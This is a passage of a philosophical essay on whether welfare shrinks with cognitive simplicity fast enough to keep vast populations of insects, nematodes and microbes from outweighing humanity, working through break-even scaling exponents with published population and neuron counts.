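# Does Lower Complexity Mean Less Welfare? Scaling as a Reply to Swamping by Simple Systems

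## The problem of numbers and the reply from small welfare

Swamping is a problem for any ethics that adds up welfare across different kinds of beings. Insects outnumber people by more than a billion to one, microbes outnumber insects, and engineers could in principle run as many simple computer programs as they could pay for. If each such being has even a small chance of feeling something, multiplying that chance by their number can give the whole class more weight than humanity, so that it determines the comparison almost alone. The scaling reply, one of several that philosophers have offered, accepts the small chance but holds that such simple systems could feel only very little, so their total welfare need not outweigh humanity's. Whether this works depends on how steeply welfare falls as systems get simpler, and researchers have no agreed way of measuring that.

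### The quantities in the sum

Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. It is narrower than consciousness, which means only having a subjective point of view on the world, as Vox explained in *What's more likely to be sentient* (2026). A creature that saw colours but never liked or disliked anything would be conscious but not sentient. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

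The remaining quantity is the welfare range. *An Introduction to the Moral Weight Project* defines it as the difference between the best and worst welfare states that an individual can realise at a time. The project comes from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of doing good and needed a common unit for benefits to people, chickens and bees. It compares welfare to water and individuals to buckets of different sizes. A litre counts the same in any bucket, so having a bigger bucket does not make an individual more important, but it does mean that more can be at stake for them. Lifespan is a separate matter, because a longer life gives an individual more time to experience welfare without widening the range. Bob Fischer reported in *New Open Access Book* that the approach has since become *Weighing Animal Welfare*, an Oxford University Press book that he edited.

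Researchers usually express a being's welfare range as a fraction of the human range, assuming the being is sentient. Multiplying that fraction by the credence that the being is sentient gives its sentience-adjusted welfare range.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone can spare either one person or 10,000 crickets an hour of pain, and that the pain takes up the same share of each one's welfare range. If the credence that crickets are sentient is 20%, and a sentient cricket has a thousandth of the human welfare range, each cricket counts for 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.0002 of a person. The 10,000 crickets together then count for two people, so they take priority. If the welfare range is instead a ten-thousandth of the human range, while the number of crickets and the credence stay the same, the crickets together count for only 0.2 of a person, and the person takes priority by five to one.

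A population's expected weight is N × p × w, where N is the number of beings, p is the credence that they are sentient, and w is their welfare range if they are. Swamping happens when N is so large that the product is large even though p and w are small by ordinary standards.

### Why the thermostat?

Discussions of minimal minds often return to the thermostat, largely because of the philosopher David Chalmers's *The Conscious Mind* (1996). Chalmers suggested that information might have a physical side and an experienced side, so that an experience accompanies every information state that a physical system realises. But information in this sense is present wherever there is causation, in car engines and compact-disc players as well as in brains. A supporter of the idea can look for further conditions that exclude the simple cases, or accept that experience is everywhere. Chalmers considered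 the thermostat, an "almost maximally simple" system, to see how bad the second option was.

A thermostat has three information states, one that leads to heating, one to cooling and one to no action. On the unrestricted view, it would have a different experience for each state, and these experiences would have no further structure. Chalmers compares them to an all-black, an all-white and an all-grey visual field, but then withdraws the comparison because even these visual fields are far too rich.

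The argument for taking this seriously moves through progressively simpler systems. Few people doubt that dogs have experiences, and there is not much more reason to doubt that mice do. Next come lizards, fish, slugs and small neural networks. At each step the system makes fewer perceptual distinctions, and the natural guess is that its experience becomes correspondingly simpler. If experience vanished somewhere along the way, either it would drop suddenly from complex to none, or it would fade in some animals while their perception stayed rich. Chalmers finds both unattractive. Any particular cut-off also looks arbitrary, because a system of *n* parts would have no experience while one of *n* + 1 parts did. Appealing to vagueness does not seem to help. It may be indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald, but it is much harder to believe that it could be indeterminate whether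 a system has any experience at all.

Chalmers presents this only as a case for keeping an open mind. *The Conscious Mind* leaves open whether panpsychism, the view that everything has some form of mind, is true, and allows that some further condition on information might exclude thermostats.

Chalmers reached the same device by a different argument in a commentary on Dan Lloyd's "What is it Like to Be a Net?" Lloyd had proposed a small artificial neural network as a model of conscious experience. Chalmers replied that it was faint-hearted to stop there. He argued that if five units will do, we should learn something from one unit too, and one unit is more or less a thermostat. He also warned that complexity as such never explains a high-level phenomenon. Life needs complexity because adaptation and reproduction need it, and if consciousness needs complexity, it is because complexity makes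 some further function possible. Nobody has identified that function. So a count of neurons or parts can at best be a proxy for whatever matters.

Critics have used the same example as an objection. The blog post *Notes on consciousness. (VIII) Is a thermostat conscious?* treats the thermostat as a test case for integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a mathematical measure of how a system's parts work together. On the post's reading, the theory implies that almost everything is conscious to some degree.

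The thermostat argument concerns experience, but welfare requires experience that feels good or bad. Nothing in Chalmers's account implies that the heating state is more pleasant than the cooling state. Thermostat sentience therefore deserves a lower credence than thermostat experience, perhaps a much lower one. That credence is still above zero, though, which is enough for swamping if there are enough thermostats.

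### Sebo's two problems

The New York University philosopher Jeff Sebo worked out what such numbers do to utilitarianism in *The Rebugnant Conclusion* (2023), a paper in the journal *Ethics, Policy & Environment*. The results depend on the premises that go in. Sebo assumes classical utilitarianism, which has these parts:

- Hedonism: pleasure is the only thing good in itself, and pain the only thing bad in itself. This puts an ant and a person on the same scale.
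- Totalism: a world is better the more pleasure and the less pain it contains in total. This lets a large number of beings make up for a small amount of pleasure in each.
- Maximising act consequentialism: an action is right if it produces the best total available. This turns the result of the sum into a duty.

Sebo also makes three empirical assumptions. The first is that many kinds of beings might be sentient, because nobody can observe another mind directly and theories of consciousness range from those on which few animals are sentient to those on which everything is. The second is that beings with larger brains and longer lives tend to have more capacity for welfare, though Sebo doubts that this capacity is a simple function of neuron count or lifespan. The third is that priorities in practice also depend on how much we can help and on indirect effects.

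The first problem adapts Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion." A population of two million people with 999,999 units of pleasure each seems better than one of a million people with a million units each, since each person has almost as much pleasure and the total nearly doubles. Four million people with 999,998 units each seems better again. Repeating this step eventually leads to an immense population whose members each have hardly any pleasure, but who have far more in total than the original million. Totalism ranks that population higher, and many people find this repugnant. Sebo extends the comparison across species. If a large ant population would enjoy more pleasure in total than a small human one, then utilitarianism implies that we should bring about the ant population, all else equal. Sebo calls this the *rebugnant conclusion*.

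That case assumes that the ants have experiences. Sebo's other problem, *Pascal's bugging*, does not. It adapts Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Pascal's mugging," in which a stranger asks for $10 and promises to return $20 tomorrow. Anyone who thinks the chance of repayment is below one half should refuse. The stranger then keeps raising the offer. If the promised sum grows faster than the victim's belief in it shrinks, handing over the money eventually has the higher expected value. Similarly, each microbe has a minute chance of being sentient and would have minute welfare if it were, but with enough microbes the total expected welfare is still large. Sebo notes that the mathematics is the same as in a more familiar case, a tiny chance of creating a vast number of happy people in the distant future. The uncertainty in that case is about whether the people will ever exist, rather than whether they would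 be sentient.

For a real-world candidate Sebo suggests nematodes, microscopic worms with about 300 neurons each.

Pascal's bugging requires one more premise than the rebugnant conclusion. Philosophers call this premise fanaticism, the view that a decision-maker should weigh every possibility, however improbable, in proportion to its probability and stakes.

Sebo thinks utilitarians should accept both conclusions in theory, because every moral theory has some implausible implications, and people who are partial to their own species and bad at grasping large numbers would find these two implausible even if they were true. In practice, Sebo expects much less upheaval for now, because we know little about how to make insect lives go well and because humanity, if it survives, could do more for every kind of being later. (In the long run, Sebo suspects, the best population would consist of beings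 either much smaller or much larger than us.) These practical points are reasons not to act on the result of the sum yet, but they don't change the result. Giving up utilitarianism wouldn't remove the issue either, since any theory with a duty to help others or to avoid harming them raises the question of how to treat small groups of large animals and large groups of small ones.

### A millionth of a human, ten billion billion times

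In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (2026), Eric Schwitzgebel and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong quantify the worry using two premises. The ethical premise is that the concern we owe a being is proportional to its capacity for experiences such as pleasure and pain. The empirical premise is that many insects have at least a millionth of the average human's capacity. The world holds about 10^19 insects, so together they would be owed as much concern as 10^13 (ten trillion) people, more than a thousand times the human population of about eight billion.

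Doubt about insect sentience does little to change this result. If we give insects a 10% chance of being sentient, their expected weight falls to that of a trillion people, which is still over a hundred times humanity's. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong imagine a citizens' panel with seats allotted by likelihood of sentience, degree of sentience and population. It would have about a hundred members representing insect interests for every one representing human interests.

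They call the millionth "not unreasonable" as a scientific view, but they do not derive it from anything, and the result depends heavily on it. They also disagree about what to make of the result. One is tempted to conclude that humanity does not deserve its usual priority, while the other would rather revise the ethical principles that lead to that conclusion.

Much smaller credences give the same kind of answer when people can produce the beings on purpose. In *Yayflies and Rebugnant Conclusions* (2025), Schwitzgebel borrows a case from Ned Beauman's novel *Venomous Lumpsucker*, in which a character breeds flies that live for a few blissful hours. Schwitzgebel sets the credence that the flies are sentient at 0.1%, and the pleasure in a fly's whole adult life at a millionth of the pleasure in a human lifetime. In the comparison, producing a hundred million flies a day costs as much as keeping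 one person alive. Over 100,000 days, a generous human lifespan, that makes 10^13 flies. Multiplying by a millionth and then by a thousandth gives 10,000 human lifetimes' worth of expected pleasure, against one for the person. (Schwitzgebel prints a thousand, but the inputs multiply to ten thousand.) Schwitzgebel invites readers who dislike the answer to consider that classical utilitarianism may be mistaken.

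### The scaling reply

Another option is to question the figure of a millionth. Proponents of the scaling reply accept nearly everything in the argument so far, including that insects, microbes and even thermostats have some chance of being sentient, that welfare can be added across individuals, and that a given amount counts equally whoever has it. But they deny that w, the welfare range of a very simple system, is large enough for such systems to swamp human welfare. They still give simple beings some weight, but they think the most a system could feel shrinks so fast as systems get simpler that N × p × w stays below the human total, even for the enormous populations that actually exist.

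Part of the reply's appeal is that it pushes on the factor with more room to move. A credence in sentience is hard to drive very low while theories of consciousness disagree so widely. Someone who gives even a 1% chance to a theory on which every information-processing system can feel good or bad cannot consistently give thermostats less than 1%. The welfare range has no such obvious floor. If a thermostat feels anything, it might feel a billionth or a trillionth of what a person can, and no one has to be dogmatic about other minds to say so. (Uncertainty about w could prop up its average in a similar way, and a defender of the reply has to reckon with that.)

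The reply also finds some support in its opponents' own premises. Sebo assumes that beings with smaller brains tend to have less capacity for welfare, and allows that some beings may feel "astronomically little" if they feel anything. In Chalmers's picture of the thermostat, very simple processing likewise goes with very simple experience.

Sebo considers a reply of this kind, on which microbes have so little expected welfare that other populations still have more in total. Sebo finds this more plausible than saying that microbes have no expected welfare, since it would be rash to rule out microbial experience altogether, but does not say that the reply succeeds. It also lets both p and w be small, whereas the scaling reply depends on w being small. In the same passage, Sebo finds at least some reason to think that microbes could carry a lot of weight in expectation.

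The scaling reply is distinct from other ways of avoiding swamping. Setting p to zero avoids it for any N, but nobody has grounds for that certainty. A less extreme option is to ignore any chance below some threshold. According to WellBeing International's review of *The Moral Circle*, a later book, Sebo holds that a being starts to merit consideration at a chance of roughly one in a thousand. A threshold like that might exclude thermostats, but it would not exclude insects if their chance is put at 10%.

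Another reply is to refuse to aggregate welfare. Someone who rejects totalism can say that no number of trivial pleasures adds up to one good human life, just as some people say that no number of headaches adds up to a death. That view would block the rebugnant conclusion even if we knew that ants were sentient and exactly how much they felt. Defenders of the scaling reply do aggregate welfare, but they expect each simple system to have so little that the total doesn't swamp human welfare.

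Because the reply still involves adding up welfare across individuals, it can't rule out swamping in every case. As long as p and w are both above zero, some population is large enough to outweigh humanity, so the reply can succeed against the insects alive today and fail against a larger population of equally simple beings. The beings in Beauman's novel suggest another weak point. Their maker removed almost everything a fly can do but kept the pleasure. If that is possible, a simple mind's experiences need not be faint, and an argument that infers little welfare from little complexity needs a further premise.

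Even if the step is sound, the reply needs a threshold for how small an insect's welfare must be, because the direction of the trend is not enough. "Smaller brains tend to have less welfare" is compatible with insects having a tenth of the human welfare range, or a trillionth. With Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong's 10^19 insects and 10% credence again, eight billion people weigh more only if an insect's welfare range is below about eight billionths of a human's, or one part in 125 million. Even a millionth is more than a hundred times too big. For a more numerous population with the same credence, the limit is lower still. The break-even exponent expresses such limits as a rate at which welfare must fall with size.

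## How fast welfare must shrink for large numbers not to win

The limit of one part in 125 million applies to one population at one credence. A defender of the scaling reply can't pick a convenient number for each other case. On this reply, welfare falls because systems get simpler, so a single rule about size should yield all the limits.

### The break-even exponent

The usual candidate for such a rule is a power law, in which welfare range is proportional to size raised to a fixed power *b*, called the scaling exponent. "Size" can mean neuron count, body mass, energy use or any other measurable proxy for welfare range.

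If an animal has a hundredth as many neurons as a person, an exponent of 0 (flat scaling) gives it the full human welfare range. Exponents between 0 and 1 are sublinear, and an exponent of one half gives it a tenth of the human range. An exponent of 1 (linear scaling) gives it a hundredth. Exponents above 1 are superlinear, and an exponent of 2 gives it a ten-thousandth.

Now compare a simple population with humanity. Humanity has N_h members of size c_h. People are certainly sentient and have a welfare range of 1 by definition, so humanity's expected weight is just N_h. The simple population has N_s members of size c_s, and the credence that they are sentient is p. Its expected weight is number × credence × welfare range:

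N_s × p × (c_s / c_h)^b

The two populations tie when this equals N_h. Dividing by N_h and moving the size term to the other side gives

p × N_s / N_h = (c_h / c_s)^b

The left side is the number of simple beings per person, discounted by the credence. The right side is the factor by which a person's welfare range exceeds that of a simple being. Taking logarithms gives the break-even exponent:

b* = ln(p × N_s / N_h) / ln(c_h / c_s)

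The break-even exponent is the number of factors of ten by which the discounted population outnumbers humanity, divided by the number of factors of ten by which a person exceeds one of its members in size. If the population outnumbers us by a factor of 10^12 and a person is 10^8 times the size of each member, the break-even exponent is 12/8 = 1.5. Humanity counts for more if the true exponent is higher than that, and the simple population counts for more if it is lower. A negative break-even exponent means that humanity would count for more even if every member of the other population had the full human welfare range.

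### Soil nematodes

Vasco Grilo, who writes about how much good different charities do per dollar, collected the inputs for fifteen populations in *Total number of neurons and welfare of animal populations* (2025). On Grilo's figures there are about 6.04 × 10^10 soil nematodes for every person. Each has 240 neurons, against 86 billion in a human brain, so a person has about 358 million times as many. If nematodes are certainly sentient, the break-even exponent is

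ln(6.04 × 10^10) / ln(3.58 × 10^8) = 24.8 / 19.7 = 1.26

Each tenfold cut in the credence lowers the break-even exponent by about 0.12. The exponent is 1.03 at a credence of one in a hundred, 0.91 at one in a thousand, and 0.56 at one in a million.

Even under linear scaling, soil nematodes outweigh humanity unless the credence that they are sentient is below about 1/169, or 0.6%. A population's weight then depends only on its total number of neurons, and soil nematodes have 169 times as many as humanity. At a credence of 10%, they have 17 times our weight. Under square-root scaling, with an exponent of one half, they would have about three times our weight even at a credence of one in a million.

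Doubt about sentience can thus substitute for steep scaling, but even a large increase in doubt reduces the required steepness only modestly. Going from certainty that nematodes are sentient to a credence of 1% lowers the required exponent by less than a quarter.

### Fish, ants and mites

The same formula gives break-even exponents for the other animals in Grilo's table:

| Population | Number per person | Neurons each | Total neurons (humanity = 1) | Break-even exponent if certainly sentient | Break-even exponent at 1% credence |
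|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmed shrimps | 28 | 86,000 | 0.00003 | 0.24 | below 0 |
| Wild mammals | 39 | 200 million | 0.09 | 0.60 | below 0 |
| Wild fish | 124,000 | 10 million | 14 | 1.29 | 0.79 |
| Soil ants | 6.2 million | 250,000 | 18 | 1.23 | 0.87 |
| Soil termites | 12 million | 100,000 | 14 | 1.20 | 0.86 |
| Soil springtails | 391 million | 6,000 | 27 | 1.20 | 0.92 |
| Soil mites | 783 million | 2,750 | 25 | 1.19 | 0.92 |
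| Soil nematodes | 60 billion | 240 | 169 | 1.26 | 1.03 |

A modest exponent is enough to keep farmed shrimps and wild mammals from outweighing humanity. The very numerous wild animals all require an exponent above 1, meaning superlinear scaling, if they are certainly sentient. Fish require the highest exponent, even though nematodes have twelve times as many neurons in total. A person has only 8,600 times as many neurons as a fish, so raising the exponent shrinks a fish's welfare range much less than a nematode's.

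Grilo compares how much welfare each population actually has, rather than how much it could gain or lose. To do this, Grilo multiplies the welfare range by a score for how well life is going, where 1 is a fully happy life and 0 a neutral one. People score 0.885. Soil animals score −0.25, which is a guess that their lives are somewhat worse than neutral. Only the absolute size of the result matters for swamping, because a huge amount of suffering can dominate a total just as a huge amount of pleasure can.

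On this measure, ants, termites, springtails, mites and nematodes together have more welfare in absolute value than humanity for exponents up to 1.24. Humans lead from 1.25. At 0.5, which is Grilo's best guess, the soil animals have about 977,000 times humanity's welfare. (At 0.19, close to the 0.188 that Grilo fitted to published welfare ranges, the multiple is 418 million.)

The crossover is close to the 1.26 for nematodes alone partly by coincidence. The lower score for soil animals' lives reduces the exponent at which nematodes tie with humanity to about 1.20, and adding the other four groups raises it again. If we compare only welfare ranges, without scoring quality of life, the five groups together tie with humanity at an exponent of about 1.32.

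Grilo also defines the welfare range in terms of expected welfare, so it already includes the credence. On that definition, an exponent of 1.25 describes how fast credence and welfare range must fall combined. The lower exponents in the last column are the relevant ones for a reader who has already discounted nematodes for probably feeling nothing, because applying Grilo's crossover as well would count the same doubt twice.

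### How reliable are the counts?

The nematode figure comes from *Soil nematode abundance and functional group composition at a global scale* (2019), in which van den Hoogen, Geisen and colleagues counted the worms in 6,759 soil samples from every continent under microscopes. They then trained a statistical model on 73 maps of climate, soil and vegetation to estimate numbers in places nobody had sampled. They estimated that roughly the top 15 centimetres of soil contains 4.4 × 10^20 nematodes, give or take 0.64 × 10^20. The model explained 86% of the variation in the data it was fitted to, but only 43% in samples held back from the fitting. It also tended to predict too many worms where they were sparse and too few where they were abundant.

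Grilo raised the total to 4.89 × 10^20 to allow for deeper soil, using a guess from Stefan Geisen, one of the survey's lead authors, that the top layer holds 90% of the worms. The neuron count is less certain. Grilo asked Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro how many neurons a typical soil nematode has and used its answer of 240. An adult has 302, and using that figure would raise nematodes' total neurons from 169 to 212 times humanity's. The neuron counts for springtails and mites are also guesses from Gemini, and the one for termites comes from a pest-control company that gives no source.

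For arthropods, the group that includes insects, spiders, mites and crustaceans, Grilo relies mostly on *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023). Rosenberg and colleagues pooled about 7,000 measurements from some 500 sites and estimated that there are 10^19 soil arthropods, with a twofold uncertainty either way. They warn that the sites cluster in rich countries and that researchers tend to sample in seasons when animals are plentiful. Their estimate of 3 × 10^18 springtails is fairly close to the 2 × 10^18 in *Globally invariant metabolism but density-diversity mismatch in springtails*. They estimate 5 × 10^16 ants, with a range from 1 × 10^16 to 9 × 10^16. Grilo got the termite count through correspondence with Yuval Rosenberg.

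This census also suggests that Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong's figure of 10^19 insects is too high. Rosenberg and colleagues get that number for all soil arthropods, and about 95% of those are mites and springtails, which zoologists don't class as insects. That leaves at most about 5 × 10^17 insects in the soil, and arthropods living above ground add little to the count. With the same 10% credence and the same millionth of a human's capacity, insects would have about six times humanity's weight, instead of more than a hundred times. They would still outweigh humanity, but a slightly smaller welfare range would erase that margin.

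*The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) mainly estimates the mass of all living things, but its supplement also lists numbers of individuals, rounded to the nearest power of ten. The supplement gives 10^15 fish, 10^21 nematodes, 10^27 protists (single-celled organisms such as amoebae) and 10^30 bacteria. The nematode figure is about twice Grilo's. Reducing Suffering's *How many wild animals are there* reproduces the full list.

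The list also contains 10^20 marine arthropods, mostly tiny crustaceans. Grilo's table omits all of them except farmed shrimps. If, only for illustration, each had as many neurons as a soil mite, together they would have about 400 times as many neurons as humanity, and their break-even exponent would be 1.35. The exponent actually required for animals could therefore well be higher than 1.26.

None of these errors changes the exponent much, because it depends on logarithms. Doubling the number of nematodes adds about 0.035, and using 302 neurons instead of 240 adds about 0.015. Even if the totals are wrong by a factor of two or three, linear scaling is still not steep enough to prevent swamping by nematodes for someone who gives them a 10% chance of sentience.

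### Bacteria and metabolic rate

A neuron count gives every organism without neurons a welfare range of zero. Grilo thinks this is too low, since having no neurons doesn't prove that an organism feels nothing. In January 2026 Grilo repeated the exercise with basal metabolic rate, the energy an organism uses at rest, adjusted to 25 °C. A person uses 82.8 watts on this measure. An average soil microbe, a bacterium or one of the similar single-celled organisms called archaea, uses about 3 × 10^−15 watts, so a person uses 2.7 × 10^16 times as much.

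The results, as multiples of humanity's welfare in absolute value, were:

| Population | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 1 | Exponent 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soil bacteria and archaea | 64 billion | 389 | 0.000002 |
| Soil animals | 95,000 | 2.1 | 0.0007 |
| Trees | 110 | 34 | 10.6 |

Changing the exponent from one half to one and a half changes the weight of soil microbes by a factor of nearly 3 × 10^16. Nothing else in the calculation has as large an effect, and nobody has measured the exponent. Grilo considers any exponent in that range reasonable.

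The literature uses two totals for microbes, and Grilo calculated the 389 from the smaller one. In *Bacteria and archaea on Earth and their abundance in biofilms*, Flemming and Wuertz (2019) count 1.2 × 10^30 cells on the whole planet. Grilo used only the quarter that live in soil, 3 × 10^29, or about 3.7 × 10^19 per person. Multiplying the number per person by the ratio of a microbe's metabolic rate to a human's gives 1,370 times humanity's energy use, and the quality-of-life scores reduce this to 389. The planet-wide total would have given about 1,560.

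Grilo divided the carbon in all the world's bacteria and archaea by the number of cells and applied this average to soil. With 3 × 10^29 cells, that implies about 19 billion tonnes of carbon in soil microbes, whereas Bar-On and colleagues estimate about 8 billion. If both the count and the mass are right, soil cells must be smaller than Grilo's average, and correcting for this would cut the 389 to about 170. The exponent at which soil microbes tie with humanity again changes little. Comparing welfare ranges alone, it is 1.19 on Grilo's figures, and using the planet-wide total would raise it to 1.23.

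Bacteria can outweigh humanity at lower credences than nematodes can. At a credence of one in a million, soil microbes still have a break-even exponent of 0.83. With square-root scaling at that credence, their expected weight would be more than 200,000 times humanity's, compared with about three times for nematodes.

Trees are the odd case in the table. They still outweigh humanity by ten to one at an exponent of 1.5, because a tree uses about a tenth as much energy as a resting person and there are over a thousand trees per person. Ignoring quality of life, the exponent would have to be about 3 for humanity to match them. A steep scaling law does little to reduce the weight of a population whose members are close to us on the chosen proxy. A higher exponent even increases a cow's welfare range, since a cow uses 3.7 times as much energy as a person.

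How nematodes compare with humanity also depends on the proxy. Together they have 169 times humanity's neurons, 1.2 times its resting energy use and, on Bar-On and colleagues' figures, a third of its carbon, so the break-even exponent drops from 1.26 for neurons to 1.01 for energy. If nematodes are certain to be sentient, the two populations tie when a nematode's welfare range is about one 60-billionth of a human's. This threshold is the same for every proxy but the matching exponent is not, so an exponent means little unless its proxy is stated.

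### A ladder of ever simpler systems

So far each population has had its own calculation. But the scaling reply has to work for all of them together, and for simpler things that nobody has listed yet. Imagine sorting every organism into size classes, each covering a factor of ten, like the rungs of a ladder that leads down from people to bacteria. Suppose the number of individuals in a class rises as size falls, in proportion to size to the power −*a*. If credence times welfare range falls in proportion to size to the power *q*, then the expected weight of a class is proportional to

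size^(−a) × size^q = size^(q − a)

When *q* is smaller than *a*, each class weighs more than the one above it, and the smallest things in existence dominate the sum. When the two are equal, every class weighs the same, and the total grows with the number of classes. Each class weighs less than the one above it only when *q* is larger than *a*.

*The sizes of life* (Tekwa, Catalano and colleagues, 2023) estimates *a* for real organisms. It combines estimates of total mass with the range of body sizes in each major group of free-living organisms, from the smallest microbes to giant sequoias. With size measured in grams of carbon, abundance is proportional to body size to the power −0.90 overall, −0.80 on land and −0.96 in the sea. An *a* of 0.9 means that each size class has about eight times as many members as the class ten times larger, so credence and welfare range together must fall more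 than eightfold with each tenfold drop in size.

If they fall only slightly faster than that, the lower classes together still outweigh the top class. If they fall tenfold per step (linear scaling), each class has 79% of the weight of the class above, and the lower classes together weigh almost four times as much as the top one. For the lower classes to weigh less in total than the top class, each must have less than half the weight of the one above, which requires *q* to exceed about 1.2.

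Humanity is also at a disadvantage because it is only part of its own size class. Tekwa and colleagues estimate that humans make up 0.055 billion tonnes of carbon. A typical class in the middle of the size range, between large microbes and small animals, holds about a billion tonnes, and the most heavily populated microbial class holds about 15 billion. If welfare scaled linearly with mass and every organism were certain to be sentient, the typical mid-range class would outweigh humanity about 18 times and the microbial class about 270 times.

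The straight line is also a simplification. Tekwa and colleagues found that a curve with two peaks, one at the size of bacteria and one at the size of large trees, fits the distribution of mass much better than a power law. The estimates for many classes are uncertain by a factor of ten or more. An average slope can hide a class with more individuals than the line predicts. Between soil ants and soil nematodes in Grilo's table, numbers rise about 9,800-fold while neurons fall only about 1,000-fold, which gives an *a* of 1.3 over that range.

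So welfare range has to keep falling as fast as numbers rise, down to the simplest organisms. Suppose it dropped a millionfold between people and mice and then levelled off. Humanity would still take priority over mice, but bacteria, which outnumber us by a factor of 10^20, would have overwhelming weight.

Falling credence can provide some of this reduction, but it may stop at a floor, such as the 1% in the thermostat case. For systems simpler than the point where credence levels off, any further reduction has to come from a smaller welfare range. Bacteria outnumber people by twenty orders of magnitude, and a drop in credence from certainty to 1% offsets two of them.

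A defender could instead say that welfare is exactly zero below some level of complexity, for example in organisms simpler than the simplest ones with neurons. But if someone is 99% sure of that cut-off, the systems below it still enter the sum with *p* = 0.01.

Linear scaling marks a natural dividing line on the ladder. Brian Tomasik, on Reducing Suffering, suggests weighting a population by its number times the square root of brain size. For N individuals with a combined brain mass M, that is N × √(M/N), or √(N × M). Splitting the same mass among a hundred times as many animals therefore makes the population count for ten times as much. For a general exponent the total is N^(1−b) × M^b. At an exponent of 1 the number of individuals drops out, and above 1 splitting reduces the total. (The same algebra applies to a fixed amount of computer hardware divided among more and smaller programs.)

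### Why a trillionth may be too much

A species' total weight depends on its numbers as well as on how much each individual can feel. A single bacterium, if it feels anything, probably feels too little to matter next to a person, but that doesn't settle how much bacteria matter in total. Most people would call a trillionth of a human's welfare range "practically nothing," and for nematodes it is small enough that they would not outweigh humans. There are 60 billion nematodes per person, so at a trillionth each they would have about 6% of humanity's weight, even if they were certainly sentient.

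Bar-On and colleagues estimate that there are about 10^30 bacteria. At the same trillionth of a human's moral weight each, they would together have more than 120 million times humanity's weight if they were certainly sentient. If we gave their sentience a one-in-a-million chance, they would still have over a hundred times humanity's weight.

A trillionth is generous for something the size of a bacterium. The average soil microbe's metabolic rate is about one part in 3 × 10^16 of a person's, so giving it a trillionth of our welfare range implies a sublinear scaling exponent of about 0.73. That is tens of thousands of times more welfare than its share of energy use would suggest. If bacteria are certainly sentient, each one's welfare range would have to be about one part in 10^20 of ours for all the world's bacteria to tie with humanity. Both fractions seem negligible, so intuition can't distinguish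 them, but a trillionth is a hundred million times larger.

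## The view that small minds have nearly as much welfare as large ones

To prevent swamping, welfare range has to fall steeply with size, but some well-developed arguments suggest that it hardly falls at all. In the most extreme version, Višak (2022) argues that members of different species have the same capacity for welfare, however much their cognitive abilities differ. This opposes what Višak takes to be the dominant view among philosophers, that cleverer beings can be much better off.

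If small minds have as much welfare as large ones, the scaling exponent is 0, and only doubt about sentience can reduce a population's weight. Humanity would then outweigh ants only if the credence that ants are sentient were below one in six million, and would outweigh nematodes only if the credence that nematodes are sentient were below one in 60 billion.

### The agent's-eye argument

On Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik compares a person who stubs a toe with a fruit fly killed by an electric shock. The person has almost a million times as many neurons, so more neural tissue may respond to the stubbed toe than to the shock. Yet the stubbed toe is trivial to the person, while the shock may be the most overwhelming event in the fly's life. The comparison suggests judging each animal's welfare from its own point of view, by how well it is doing relative to the range of experiences it can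 have. The absolute number of pain signals then matters much less.

Tomasik illustrates the idea with Harry the human and Sam the snail. Harry is doing jumping jacks to music when 500 neurons start signalling pain in his knee. The music and exercise produce 500 "I like this" messages, and he is unsure whether to continue. A minute later only 50 pain neurons are firing, so Harry decides that his knee doesn't really hurt and carries on. Sam is moving towards an object that arouses him, and his nervous system produces five "I like this" messages. An experimenter then gives him a shock that produces 50 "ouch" messages, and he recoils at once.

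Harry and Sam have the same number of pain signals, but Harry has ten times as many pleasant signals as painful ones, and Sam has ten times as many painful signals as pleasant ones. Harry might describe his pain as barely noticeable, while Sam, if he could talk, might describe his pain as among the worst he has felt recently.

To get from this story to a claim about welfare ranges, we have to give each mind a scale from its own worst state to its best and treat all these scales as equally long. Extra neurons might then let a mind distinguish more points on its scale, but they wouldn't lengthen it.

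Carl Shulman, who discussed the question with Tomasik, objected that Harry could still make choices if all his pleasures and pains were ten times weaker. His faintest feelings would vanish or merge, but he could still decide what to eat and where to go. He would also remember his earlier experiences and could say that they had been stronger, richer and more morally important. So it seems that Harry's feelings could change in strength while their ratios stayed the same.

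Tomasik replied that Harry's memory lets him compare his present feelings only with his own earlier ones. If Sam's feelings became ten times weaker, Sam too would report that the old ones had been stronger.

I think both points are right, and together they leave the comparison between Harry and Sam open.

 

Shulman's case shows that the ratio between an animal's signals doesn't determine how strong its feelings are. Tomasik's reply shows that memory can't provide a scale shared by two minds. Choices can't provide one either, because an agent's utility function (a score for how much it prefers each outcome) predicts the same behaviour when every number in it is doubled. The agent's-eye argument is therefore a good reason not to infer welfare from a raw count of signals, but it assumes without showing that the scales are equally long.

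Tomasik would not expect a proof, because he thinks "how much" conscious emotion a brain contains is partly a moral judgement with no objectively right answer. He is undecided between weighting minds by size and weighting them all equally, and thinks neither is quite right in its pure form.

### What do the extra neurons do?

Another, more modest argument for gentle scaling is that most of the extra neurons in a large brain have little to do with how intense its feelings can be. This argument doesn't require equal scales.

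A bee has about 950,000 neurons and a person roughly 100,000 times as many. But the relevant number is how many neurons produce pain, and Tomasik conjectures in Reducing Suffering that a larger share of them do so in insects, because human brains do so much else. Human brains may also do the same job less efficiently, since bees evolved under tight limits on brain size and energy. Tomasik quotes the biologists Chittka and Niven, who say that larger brains contain more copies of the same circuits. These copies add precision, detail and storage, but are unlikely to produce the qualitative shifts in behaviour that people often assume.

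Counts of distinct behaviours also give this view some support. Researchers have listed 59 for honeybee workers, compared with 22 for moose, 44 for De Brazza monkeys and 123 for bottlenose dolphins. These counts depend on what an observer treats as one behaviour (removing corpses from the hive is one of the bee's 59), and a varied repertoire need not mean strong feelings. But the counts show that at least one trait people associate with rich minds grows far more slowly than neuron count.

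Tomasik's rough guess is that a person matters at most 100 times as much as a cockroach, despite having about 100,000 times as many neurons. That corresponds to an exponent of 2/5 on neuron count. With that exponent, each soil nematode would have about 1/2,600 of a person's weight, and all soil nematodes together would have about 23 million times humanity's.

### How Rethink Priorities estimates welfare ranges

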